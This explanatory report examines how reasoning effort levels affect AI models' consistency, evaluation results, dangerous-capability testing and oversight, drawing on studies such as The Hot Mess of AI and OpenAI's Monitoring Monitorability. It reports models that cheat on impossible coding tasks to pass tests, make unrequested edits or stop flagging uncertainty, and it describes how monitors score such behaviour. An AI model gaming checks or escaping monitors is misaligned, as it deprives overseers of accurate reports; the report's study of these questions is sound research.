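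There is little evidence on how honesty varies with effort level. The closest result here comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found that models often stopped saying they didn't know an answer when they thought for longer. A model that reasons its way to a wrong date isn't lying, but a user who relies on it to flag its uncertainty is worse off.

Developers' safety figures don't always separate results by setting. Anthropic plots many capability scores by effort level for Claude Fable 5.1 and its less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5.1, but gives only one refusal rate per model in a test of harmful computer tasks. Claude Opus 5's rate of 93.75 percent averages runs with and without thinking. That average could come from equal rates in both modes, or from 100 percent in one and 87.5 percent in the other. Claude Mythos 5.1's rate of 85.71 percent comes only from runs with thinking, so the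 eight-point gap between it and Opus 5 may partly reflect the difference in settings.

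## Does longer thinking make behaviour more consistent?

Two models that both refuse 86 percent of harmful requests can behave very differently. One might refuse the same 86 of 100 requests in every run and always comply with the other 14. The other might refuse each request in 86 percent of runs. A tester can list the requests on which the first model fails but can't predict which runs of the second will go wrong. To tell such cases apart, researchers run a model many times on the same questions and separate the error that stays the same across runs from the error that varies.

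### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Take a question with two options, and give a run a score of 1 if the model picks the right one and 0 if it doesn't. The squared error of a run, (1 − score)², is then 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. If the model is right in a share p of its runs, its average score is p and its average error is 1 − p. The bias is the distance between the average score and a perfect score of 1. The variance is the average squared distance between single runs and the average score. Together they make up the whole error:

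error = bias² + variance

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p × (1 − p)

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

| Runs with the right answer | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

For a single question with two options, error-incoherence equals p, the probability that the model answers correctly, so it rises as the model improves. The measure describes the kind of errors a model makes, not how many. It is undefined for a model that is always right, because there is no error to divide up.

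With more options, wrong answers can also differ from one another. A model that is always wrong on a four-option question scores 0 if it always picks the same wrong option, but 1/3 if it picks the three wrong options equally often.

For a set of questions, researchers divide the total variance by the total error. Suppose a model always gets 95 of 100 easy questions right and always gets the other five wrong, perhaps because the answer key is faulty. Its error-incoherence is 0. If it gets each of 100 hard two-option questions right in 60 percent of runs, its error-incoherence is 0.6. In this example, error-incoherence is higher where accuracy is lower, the reverse of the pattern in the table, so it can't be interpreted without also knowing the accuracy.

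### Questions that draw longer thinking

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this split to ask how advanced AI will fail. It might steadily pursue a wrong goal, which would appear as bias, or act inconsistently, which would appear as variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all from 2025.

The tasks included two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU. They also included SWE-bench, in which agents fix reported problems in real software, and questionnaires about attitudes that matter for safety, such as willingness to be shut down. Each question or task was run at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the prompt contained one of ten sets of sample questions, and each set was run three times. The variance on these tests therefore comes from changes in the prompt as well as random sampling.

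On the multiple-choice tests, the main results for the Anthropic and OpenAI models come from a version that asked for the probability of each option, so a model could divide probability among the options instead of guessing one. The main measure uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is how far one set of probabilities is from another, instead of squared error, which gave the same pattern. On SWE-bench, Hägele and colleagues recorded which of a task's software tests the agent's code passed in each run, and treated each test like a question with a right and a wrong answer.

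They then sorted the questions by average reasoning trace length and divided them into equal-sized groups. Error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer traces, and on SWE-bench it was higher for tasks on which the agents took more actions. Error-incoherence and its rise with trace length were almost the same for Qwen3 models of every size, although the larger models were more accurate. Hägele and colleagues say their most robust finding is that variance dominates on long tasks.

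Some safety questions were open-ended, so they had no right answer against which to measure bias. For these, Hägele and colleagues used a separate model to turn each final answer into a list of numbers, and measured how much the lists varied. With few exceptions, they varied more on questions that led to longer thinking. On one multiple-choice question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two options in almost every run, but Hägele and colleagues chose this example because its variance was among the highest.

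### Longer and shorter runs on the same question

Models think longer on harder questions, and accuracy was lower in the groups with longer traces. To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each GPQA question at that question's median length, so both halves contained the same questions. They did the same on SWE-bench, using the number of actions instead of length.

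Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one. To see how this can happen, suppose a model always gets one question right and another wrong in short runs, but gets each right half the time in long runs. Accuracy is 50 percent in both cases, but error-incoherence is 0 for the short runs and 0.5 for the long ones.

The comparison above relies on natural variation in run length. For a controlled comparison, Hägele and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 4's thinking budget in steps from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens and ran the OpenAI models at low, medium and high effort. Larger budgets improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This reduction was much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between naturally long and short runs.

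The two findings are compatible because an unusually long run at a fixed setting may be the result of a mistake, while a larger budget lengthens ordinary runs too. Suppose some runs contain no mistakes and always reach the right answer. In the others, the model makes a mistake, uses three times as many tokens and reaches the right answer half the time.

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
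| Smooth runs | 60%, with 2,000 tokens | 70%, with 3,000 tokens |
| Troubled runs | 40%, with 6,000 tokens | 30%, with 9,000 tokens |
| Average length | 3,600 tokens | 4,800 tokens |
| Right answers | 80% | 85% |
| Chance that two runs agree | 68% | about 75% |

At either thinking budget, long runs are less consistent than short ones. Raising the budget still makes two runs more likely to agree, because fewer runs go wrong. An unusually long trace therefore gives an operator some reason to distrust the answer, but no reason to expect that a lower budget would have made it more reliable.

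If this were a single question with two options, its error-incoherence would rise from 0.80 to 0.85, although the runs agree more often. The measure falls only when variance shrinks by a larger proportion than bias squared. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets lowered it by giving models more room to go back and correct mistakes. They could not check this directly because the companies don't publish how their budgets work. As a rough test, they counted how often "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's traces. On GPQA the count had no clear relation to error-incoherence, and on MMLU the traces with more "Wait" were less consistent.

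### Averaging over runs

Running a model several times and averaging the answers reduces variance more reliably. If the runs are independent and E is the number averaged, then

error = bias² + variance ÷ E

A model that is right in 60 percent of runs has a squared bias of 0.16 and a variance of 0.24. Averaging eight runs cuts the variance to 0.03, so the error falls from 0.40 to 0.19 and error-incoherence from 0.60 to 0.16. Averaging more runs can't bring the error below the squared bias of 0.16.

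Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini on GPQA. They collected 320 runs per question and averaged the probabilities over groups of up to 32 runs. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias did not change.

Someone who needs a single answer can take a majority vote over many runs instead, but this may make the model consistently wrong. On a two-option question, a vote of 101 runs is right about 98 percent of the time if single runs are right 60 percent of the time, but wrong about 98 percent of the time if single runs are right only 40 percent of the time. Voting also multiplies the computation needed. It suits questions better than actions, because an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't go back and take a vote over several attempts.

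Even so, several short runs can be a better use of tokens than one long one. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeatedly inserted "Wait" to lengthen the traces of three models, a method called budget forcing. The models had up to 8 billion parameters and were all trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On school mathematics, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2 to 87.3 percent as its average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 percent at about 16,000. Spending about 16,000 tokens on separate runs and taking a vote gave accuracy 10 points higher than a single ordinary run.

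The forced traces also made the answers more varied. Ghosal and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is 0 when all answers are the same and grows as they spread out. It rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the average trace grew to about 6,100 tokens. They argue that the early gain in accuracy came from this spread and not from better reasoning. In their simplified model, answers are points on a line and the reward is highest at the right one. If d is the distance from the model's typical answer to the right one, and s is the combined width of the spread of answers and of the reward curve, the average reward is proportional to

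(1 ÷ s) × exp(−d² ÷ 2s²)

This is largest when s equals d. With d = 2, it is 0.14 at s = 1, 0.30 at s = 2 and 0.22 at s = 4. Some extra spread puts more answers near the right one, but too much leaves fewer there. The comparison with mathematics problems is loose, because a number close to the right answer is still wrong. Forcing a small model to continue past the point where it would have stopped is also different from giving a larger budget to a model trained to use one, so these results don't contradict the slight improvement that Hägele and colleagues found.

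### Two objections

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, objects to the measure itself. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent's actions don't fit together. But a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely "incoherent" by the technical definition, even though it rarely makes mistakes. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would be perfectly coherent. The post concludes that the measure can't show whether a very capable AI would pursue goals contrary to people's interests.

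The post also disputes the study's emphasis on larger models being more incoherent "in several settings". It argues that consistency stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. On each multiple-choice test, error-incoherence in Google's Gemma 3 models fell with size for four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only for the hardest group. The post accepts that the study could fairly have reported the link between incoherence and reasoning length.

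In a reply under the post, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. The researcher suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the ICLR website still uses "incoherence", while the revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

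The revised paper still predicts that advanced AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The experiments give only weak support for this because they measure errors on questions with known answers. A system that answered all of them correctly but pursued a different goal in some rare situation would show no error. The measure is better suited to telling an operator whether running a task again is likely to fix a failure.

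The other objection is that hard questions may cause both long traces and scattered answers, in which case the rise across groups of questions would be weak evidence about the effect of thinking itself. The median split largely addresses this because it compares runs on the same question. Accuracy was also similar in both halves, so the longer half does not simply contain more failures.

But a different property of the questions could still explain the result. On many questions, a short argument may be plausible for only one or two of the options, while a long one could be plausible for all four. Longer runs would then end in more varied answers no matter who was answering, and the split would not let us detect this. It also can't separate the effect of length from that of an early mistake. When Hägele and colleagues changed the length directly by setting budgets, the effect was small and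 mostly in the opposite direction.

### Other evidence on effort and consistency

Other studies have varied effort and measured consistency in different ways, with mixed results. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran three models ten times at each effort level from minimal to high. The models used more tokens at each higher level, but their scores did not reliably improve or become less variable. Ten runs can reveal only large changes in variability, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter.

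*Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026) found a large improvement on one long task. Agents built the same web application from a detailed specification, and a person scored 14 features, for a maximum total of 42. The table shows how many of six runs with Claude Opus 4.7 worked perfectly without correction.

| Condition | High effort | Extra-high effort |
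|---|---|---|
| Specification only | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| With a browser-testing tool | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| With a long prompt asking for polished design | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| With a one-paragraph version of that prompt | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

With the specification only, scores ranged from 39 to 42 at high effort and were always 42, the maximum, at extra-high effort. The runs became consistent because they all reached that maximum, which doesn't show how much they would vary on a harder task. The median run produced 46,000 output tokens at high effort and 45,000 at extra-high, so raising the effort level can change results without increasing output. The one-paragraph design prompt removed the benefit entirely. An operator who measures consistency with one prompt therefore can't assume it will hold with another. Mehta did not randomize the conditions, and the study covers only one task.

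Users have few other ways to make such a model's output more repeatable. Mehta notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject requests to change the sampling settings, so a developer can't set them to always choose the most likely token.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency of outcome from consistency of the path an agent takes and of the resources it uses. In Mehta's runs at extra-high effort, all six applications built from the specification alone worked, but the code that controls their appearance ranged from 174 to 468 lines, so an engineer who had to maintain or audit them would find six different programs.

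Effort made almost no difference to consistency when there was no single right answer. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) tested product recommendations from models with web search, running each of 50 prompts 30 times. The overlap between two lists was the number of brands they shared, divided by the number of different brands on either list. Between low and high effort, the average overlap went from 0.50 to 0.54 for GPT-5.4 mini and from 0.61 to 0.59 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Rewording the question without changing its meaning reduced the overlap to 0.29. The researchers work for a company, Unusual, and use the results to criticize commercial tools that track how often AI systems mention a brand.

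When questions have a right answer, thinking can make a model less sensitive to wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared six Qwen3 models with and without long reasoning. Reasoning improved both accuracy and agreement between rewordings, though many answers still changed. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 pairs of equivalent logic problems about what is in front of or behind what. At a problem size of 1,024, the model was nearly perfect at medium and high effort, but at low effort only 78 percent of pairs passed the consistency test. At twice that size, the model at high effort solved 94 percent of the original problems but only 65 percent of the equivalent versions. More thinking extended the range of problem sizes over which the model was consistent, but a test that stopped at 1,024 would have missed the failure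 beyond it.

Greater consistency isn't always an improvement. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models took a graduate economics exam five times, with and without misleading passages in the questions. The passages made models that reason by default slightly less consistent, but they made models without a reasoning mode slightly more consistent, because those models kept returning the same wrong answer. A user who asked such a model again and got the same reply would be falsely reassured.

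A model's answers to a single set of questions can also be inconsistent with each other. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether models' probability estimates were consistent. For example, the probability of an event should equal the average of its probabilities in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. The two models with the most consistent estimates reasoned the least. When different wordings of a question led the same model to reason for longer, its estimates became neither more nor less consistent.

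## Does a test at one setting hold for the others?

A test result describes a system at the setting the tester used. The company that runs the system may later sell it at another setting or change the default after customers have tested it. Anthropic changed the default for Claude Code, its coding agent, in March 2026.

### A changed default in Claude Code

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, the default effort level was high. For some users, the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default to medium. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, internal tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence" at medium effort, with much shorter waits on most tasks. Medium effort also avoided the occasional very long waits and made users' allowances last longer.

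Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added a notice at startup and a selector for the effort level, but most people stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the old default on April 7. By then another change was also causing problems, and a third followed a few days later.

| Change | In effect | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly lower intelligence, shorter waits |
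| Software deleted the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetful, repetitive work and odd choices of tools |
| New instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | A 3 percent drop on one evaluation |

The deletion was meant to happen once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it happened again on every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices.

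Of these three changes, only the lower default was in effect between March 4 and March 25, so complaints from those weeks are the best evidence about effort alone. They are still weak evidence, because Anthropic gives no measurements of the loss and says the complaints were hard at first to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

The change in effort doesn't explain some of the best-known complaints well. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, describes an analysis that appears to be by Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at AMD. It found that Claude had begun to edit code after reading fewer files, as one would expect at lower effort. But the shift started in late February, before Anthropic lowered the default effort. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had stopped showing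 users the full reasoning trace. A research manager at Microsoft complained of sloppy work with effort set to max. The lower default can't explain that, though the deletion bug might.

We therefore can't infer from this case how much worse medium effort made the work. Anthropic reversed the change because users preferred more intelligence to shorter waits, and its earlier finding of a slight loss may well have been correct. Even a slight average loss can include a large loss on the hard tasks some users care about most.

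The case shows that a product can change while the model behind it stays the same. Claude Code sets the default effort level and sends it to the model with each request. A customer who tested Opus 4.6 directly through Anthropic's API at high effort would have found no change in March, while colleagues using Claude Code were getting medium effort.

### How many tasks it takes to detect a small drop

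Anthropic spent several weeks testing the instruction to write less before releasing it, and saw no decline. The 3 percent drop appeared only when the company ran a broader set of evaluations. A drop of about that size is hard to detect even in a well-run test.

Suppose a model solves 70 percent of tasks at the old default and 67 percent at the new one. A tester runs a separate random sample of tasks at each setting and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop (a power of 80 percent). If the settings were equally good, the test should raise a false alarm only 5 percent of the time. The number of tasks needed at each setting is

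(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 3,760

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The middle bracket is the sum of the variances of a pass-or-fail score at the two settings. Since the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many tasks.

Many benchmarks are far smaller. Among the dozens that the testing firm Artificial Analysis lists, Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests work at a command line, has 66 tasks, and FrontierCode 2.0 has 132. If a tester used a different set of 66 tasks at each setting and ran each task once, a model with a 70 percent success rate at one setting would have to do about 23 points worse at another for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop.

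Running the same tasks at both settings makes the comparison more sensitive, because a task that passes at both or fails at both doesn't show which setting is better. McNemar's test, the standard test for such pairs, uses only the tasks with different results. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows that the test's power rises as two systems agree on more tasks. The table gives the number of tasks needed to detect the same drop from 70 to 67 percent.

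| Only the old default passes | Only the new default passes | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 430 |
| 9% | 6% | 1,300 |
| 16.5% | 13.5% | 2,610 |
| 23.1% | 20.1% | 3,760 |

In the last row, the results at the two settings are unrelated, so pairing doesn't help. Randomness between runs brings a comparison closer to this case, because a model that solves a task only half the time will often get different results on two runs, even at the same setting.

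A tester can reduce this randomness by running each task several times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models, which also works for two settings:

tasks needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ₁² ÷ K + σ₂² ÷ K) ÷ δ²

Here δ is the difference to be detected, and K is the number of runs of each task at each setting. The σ terms are the variances between runs at the two settings, and ω² measures how much the true difference between the settings varies from task to task. Miller's example uses a test with 198 questions, the same number as the science test GPQA Diamond. Going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect from about 13 points to 7.5. With the same numbers, even an unlimited number of runs would leave it at about 6.6 points, because more runs don't reduce ω².

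That limit applies when the tester wants to draw conclusions about tasks in general. If the only question is whether the score on a fixed set of tasks has changed, only the variation between runs matters, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains. With Miller's value for that variation (1/6), a company could detect a 3-point change on 66 fixed tasks by running each task about 44 times at each setting. But the change might not carry over to other tasks.

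Reported margins of error can make a test look more sensitive than it is. If a benchmark asks several questions about one text, a model that misunderstands the text may get them all wrong, so the questions are not independent. On a reading test called DROP, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error, which measures how far a score is likely to be from its true value. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. A difference reported as two standard errors, just enough to count as significant, would then really be only 0.8 to 1.2.

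Running many evaluations makes false alarms more likely. If a company runs 20 independent evaluations after a harmless change, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will show a drop. It still makes sense to revert the change, as Anthropic did with its instruction to write less, when reverting has little downside.

A popular product handles many more tasks than any benchmark, but usage didn't reveal the problem at once because most of these tasks have no pass-or-fail score and the people who complain are not a random sample. In Claude Code, the three changes also reached different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Internal use didn't help at first either, because two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug hard to reproduce.

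A gradual rollout avoids some of these difficulties. If a company gives the new default to a randomly chosen half of its users, any other fault that appears that week should affect both halves about equally, so the company can compare how often users in each half undo the agent's work or repeat a request. Anthropic says it will add gradual rollouts and trial periods for changes that might reduce intelligence, and will have more of its staff use the same version as customers.

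### Scores from different settings side by side

Comparing published scores is harder still, because companies and testing firms run different models at different effort levels. Artificial Analysis's figures for guessing are a good example. AA-Omniscience asks factual questions and lets a model decline to answer. The firm calculates what it calls the hallucination rate as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

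The rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. The figures in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and from the benchmark's own page.

| Model | Effort level | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | max | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | max | 55% |
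| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | max | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | max | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | high | 4% |

The top setting for these two Gemini models was high, so Artificial Analysis was comparing models at their highest settings. This rule is consistent, but it doesn't equalize computation. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, Argon used 62,000 output tokens per task at high effort, more than twice the 27,000 that GPT-6 Astra used at max.

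Carbon's rate nearly triples between medium and high effort, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that longer thinking can make a model less willing to say it doesn't know. But that increase is only 7 points, and the gap between Carbon at high effort and Claude Opus 5.5 at max is 39 points. Effort would explain much of that gap only if it affected Opus 5.5 far more strongly than it affects Carbon. Testing Opus 5.5 at each of its levels would show whether it does.

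The rate also leaves out the questions a model gets right. Carbon answered 58 percent of all questions correctly, so a rate of 11 percent means it got about 5 percent of all questions wrong. Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With its rate of 50 percent, this implies it got about 65 percent right and 17 percent wrong. Someone who can check every answer might prefer Opus 5.5, while someone who can't would probably prefer Carbon.

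The highest setting isn't always best for a given task. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 on the Intelligence Index at extra-high effort. But on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, Neon scored 33.4 percent at high effort and 28.0 percent at extra-high. A law firm that chose Neon for its overall score and used the same setting could pay more for worse results on documents.

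Some companies report each benchmark score at whichever setting gave the best result. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included the note "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. A customer who uses one setting for everything may not be able to reproduce all the scores.

Picking the highest score also exaggerates performance because it favors lucky results. Suppose a model would solve 70 percent of tasks at each of five effort levels, and a company tests each level on a different sample of 100 tasks. The best of the five scores will average about 75 percent, even though effort makes no difference. If the company tests all five levels on the same tasks, the scores tend to rise and fall together, so the exaggeration is smaller.

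The first version of the announcement also listed a score of 5.5 percent for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, while later versions listed 11.5 percent. OpenAI told Forlini that the higher score came from a reasoning level it doesn't sell for that model, and that it was considering listing the lower score again. The lower score is more useful to customers, but the higher one matters more for judging what the model could do if used by OpenAI's staff or by a thief who had copied its parameters.

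If another model grades the answers, its effort level can affect the scores too. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) ran Gemini 3.1 Pro as a grader on 200 proofs. Raising its effort from default to high increased its reasoning from about 2,400 to 10,400 tokens and quadrupled the cost. Its pass-or-fail verdicts agreed with the reference grades 84 percent of the time at both settings, though ten verdicts changed. For GPT-OSS-120B, on a different sample, agreement rose from 72 percent at minimal effort to 84 percent at extra-high. If the people running a benchmark switched a GPT-OSS-120B grader to a lower effort to save money, every model's score could change even though the models had not.

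Publishing results at every level avoids many of these problems. Artificial Analysis (2026) did so for GPT-6 Astra, whose average cost per task on the Intelligence Index ranged from $0.82 at low effort to $3.26 at max. At every level, no other model in the comparison scored higher for the same cost or less. A buyer can use such results to find the level beyond which further gains aren't worth the extra cost.

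### Computation budgets in tests of dangerous capabilities

Tests of dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, differ from product comparisons because the tester needs to know what a determined person could get the model to do. Underestimating the model is therefore more dangerous than overestimating it, and a low score may mean only that the model ran out of tokens.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied how much this matters. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models from 2025 and 2026 much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. The table compares the usual limits with the study's limits for three of the benchmarks: HealthBench (medicine), Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) and FrontierMath (advanced mathematics).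 Each limit covers everything the model reads and writes during one attempt.

| Test | Usual budget, tokens | Budget in the study, tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times |

They also used earlier data from the institute's cybersecurity tests. In one set of 71 tasks, the model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Another test, The Last Ones, is a single simulated attack with 32 steps and a limit of 100 million tokens.

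Such budgets are much larger than the amount of text a model can take in at once, so whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier part. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one version of the test, software reported whether each answer was right, and in the other it only confirmed that the answer was saved. Each model made five attempts at every task in each version.

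McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens the model had used when it solved each task, so a single set of long attempts shows the share of tasks solved within 100,000 tokens, within a million, and so on. Scores kept rising well past the usual budgets on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, the cybersecurity tests and Terminal-Bench, and rose less on other benchmarks. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget can understate progress. In a made-up example, an older model might solve 30 percent of tasks within a million tokens and 32 percent within ten million, while a newer one solves 33 and 55 percent. A test that stops at a million tokens would show 3 points of progress instead of the 23 at ten million.

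If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the final score is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues cite earlier studies for this, including one from 2026 by the research groups Epoch AI and METR. If a model solves 40 percent of break-in tasks within 50 million tokens and the curve is still rising, the test has not shown that the model is below a danger threshold of 50 percent. A flat curve is more reassuring, but it may be due to some other restriction, such as a time limit or poor summaries of the model's earlier work.

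The results depend on the feedback as well as the budget. On an exam question, a model that learns whether each answer is right can eliminate wrong answers one at a time, which a real user usually can't do. But an intruder normally knows whether a break-in has worked, so feedback is more realistic in the cybersecurity tests. The evidence from mathematics is limited because the study used only 12 FrontierMath problems.

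The study varied the total number of tokens but not the effort level. The OpenAI models ran at high effort and the Anthropic models at extra-high, with at most 16,000 thinking tokens each time the software called the model. McFadyen and colleagues chose that limit because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks there. Their curves therefore show how much an agent gains from working longer, not from thinking longer before each step.

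Testing only at maximum effort may be a reasonable shortcut for capabilities, but not for conduct. More thinking made GPT-oss-120b's responses safer but led Claude Fable 5.1 to make more unrequested edits. A developer that tests refusals only at maximum effort could miss failures at a lower-effort setting that most of its customers use. Averaging results across settings can also hide these failures.

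The law leaves most of these choices to developers. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and companies can sign it to help show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, signatories should draw out a model's full capabilities when they test for serious risks, and adjusting the test's computation is listed as one way to do so. The tests should also match what realistic misusers could achieve and how people are expected to use the model. The code doesn't set a token budget or require a result for each effort level. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to summarize their assessments of new models, but it doesn't prescribe test settings either.

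### What a sound test reports

A result is easier to interpret if the tester states how it was produced. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) asks testers to report the token limit and what happens when a response reaches it, the rule for extracting the answer, the prompt and scoring method, the sampling settings, the exact model version and set of tasks, and the uncertainty. For a model with effort levels, the report should also give the level used, the default at the time, and the grader's level if a model graded the responses.

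The most useful result is a curve with a score for every level a customer can choose. Testing only the lowest and highest levels can miss the best score, which may lie between them, as it did for Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode. Each point on the curve should include the spread between repeated runs, the typical cost and wait, and the cost and wait of the slowest few percent. Rare long waits, which an average would have hidden, led Anthropic to change Claude Code's default.

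A large company can afford to measure a full curve. Testing five effort levels on 200 tasks, with five runs of each, takes 5,000 attempts. This would cost about $4,000 to $16,000 at the $0.82 to $3.26 per task that GPT-6 Astra cost on the Intelligence Index. A small customer could test only the one or two levels it might use.

When the default changes, a company can compare the old and new settings on the same tasks. It should decide beforehand how large a drop it would accept, because a small test can miss a real difference. Suppose the limit is 3 points and the settings give different results on 15 percent of tasks. A test of about 1,030 tasks would have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a larger drop if the settings are equally good, and a 5 percent risk of accepting the new setting if it scores a full 3 points lower.

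The test itself also needs checking. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an earlier method for measuring whether faster serving affects quality, and that method included two checks. One compares two samples from the same model under the same conditions, where the test should find no difference. The other makes a change known to matter, which the test should detect. A company could use the old default for the first check and a much lower effort level for the second.

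Changes other than a new default can also be a reason to repeat a test. The deletion bug and the instruction to write less both made Claude Code worse without changing the effort level, and Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. Developers who use the programming interface can set the effort level in every request so that a new default doesn't affect them. They would still need to test again after moving to a new model version, since Anthropic sometimes recalibrates the levels.

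## What can a monitor see when the amount of thinking varies?

Tests can't cover every request a system will receive, so companies also monitor their models in use. A monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads a record of what a model did and flags signs of misconduct. The record may include the reasoning trace, whose length depends on the effort level and the model's choices. An operator who lowers the effort level to save time may therefore leave the monitor less to read.

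### How to score a monitor

Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can infer a stated property of a model's behavior from the record it receives. It depends on the monitor as well as the model. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a trace written in French, which may contain all the evidence but is useless to a monitor that doesn't understand French. The paper presents 13 evaluations of three kinds.

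In intervention tests, the researchers change one thing in the prompt, and the monitor has to judge whether the change influenced the answer. For example, they add a statement to a multiple-choice question that a Stanford professor has indicated the answer is D. Process tests use mathematics and physics problems for which experts have listed the theorems that any known solution needs. If the model gets the right answer, the monitor has to find one of the listed solutions in the record. Outcome-property tests look for behavior that the researchers can confirm independently. For example, if a coding task is impossible but the model's code passes the tests, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should detect it.

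The score is

true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags runs that have the property, and the true negative rate is how often it doesn't flag runs that lack it. The monitor's score is the product of the two. A monitor that flags 80 percent of cheating runs and doesn't flag 95 percent of honest runs scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Flipping a coin scores 0.25, and flagging every run scores 0.

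This score doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves, so researchers can use it to compare models that cheat at different rates. For the same reason, it doesn't show how many alarms are false. If one run in 1,000 involves cheating, the monitor that scores 0.76 raises about 62 false alarms for every true one. Guan and colleagues expect fewer false alarms in ordinary use than in their tests.

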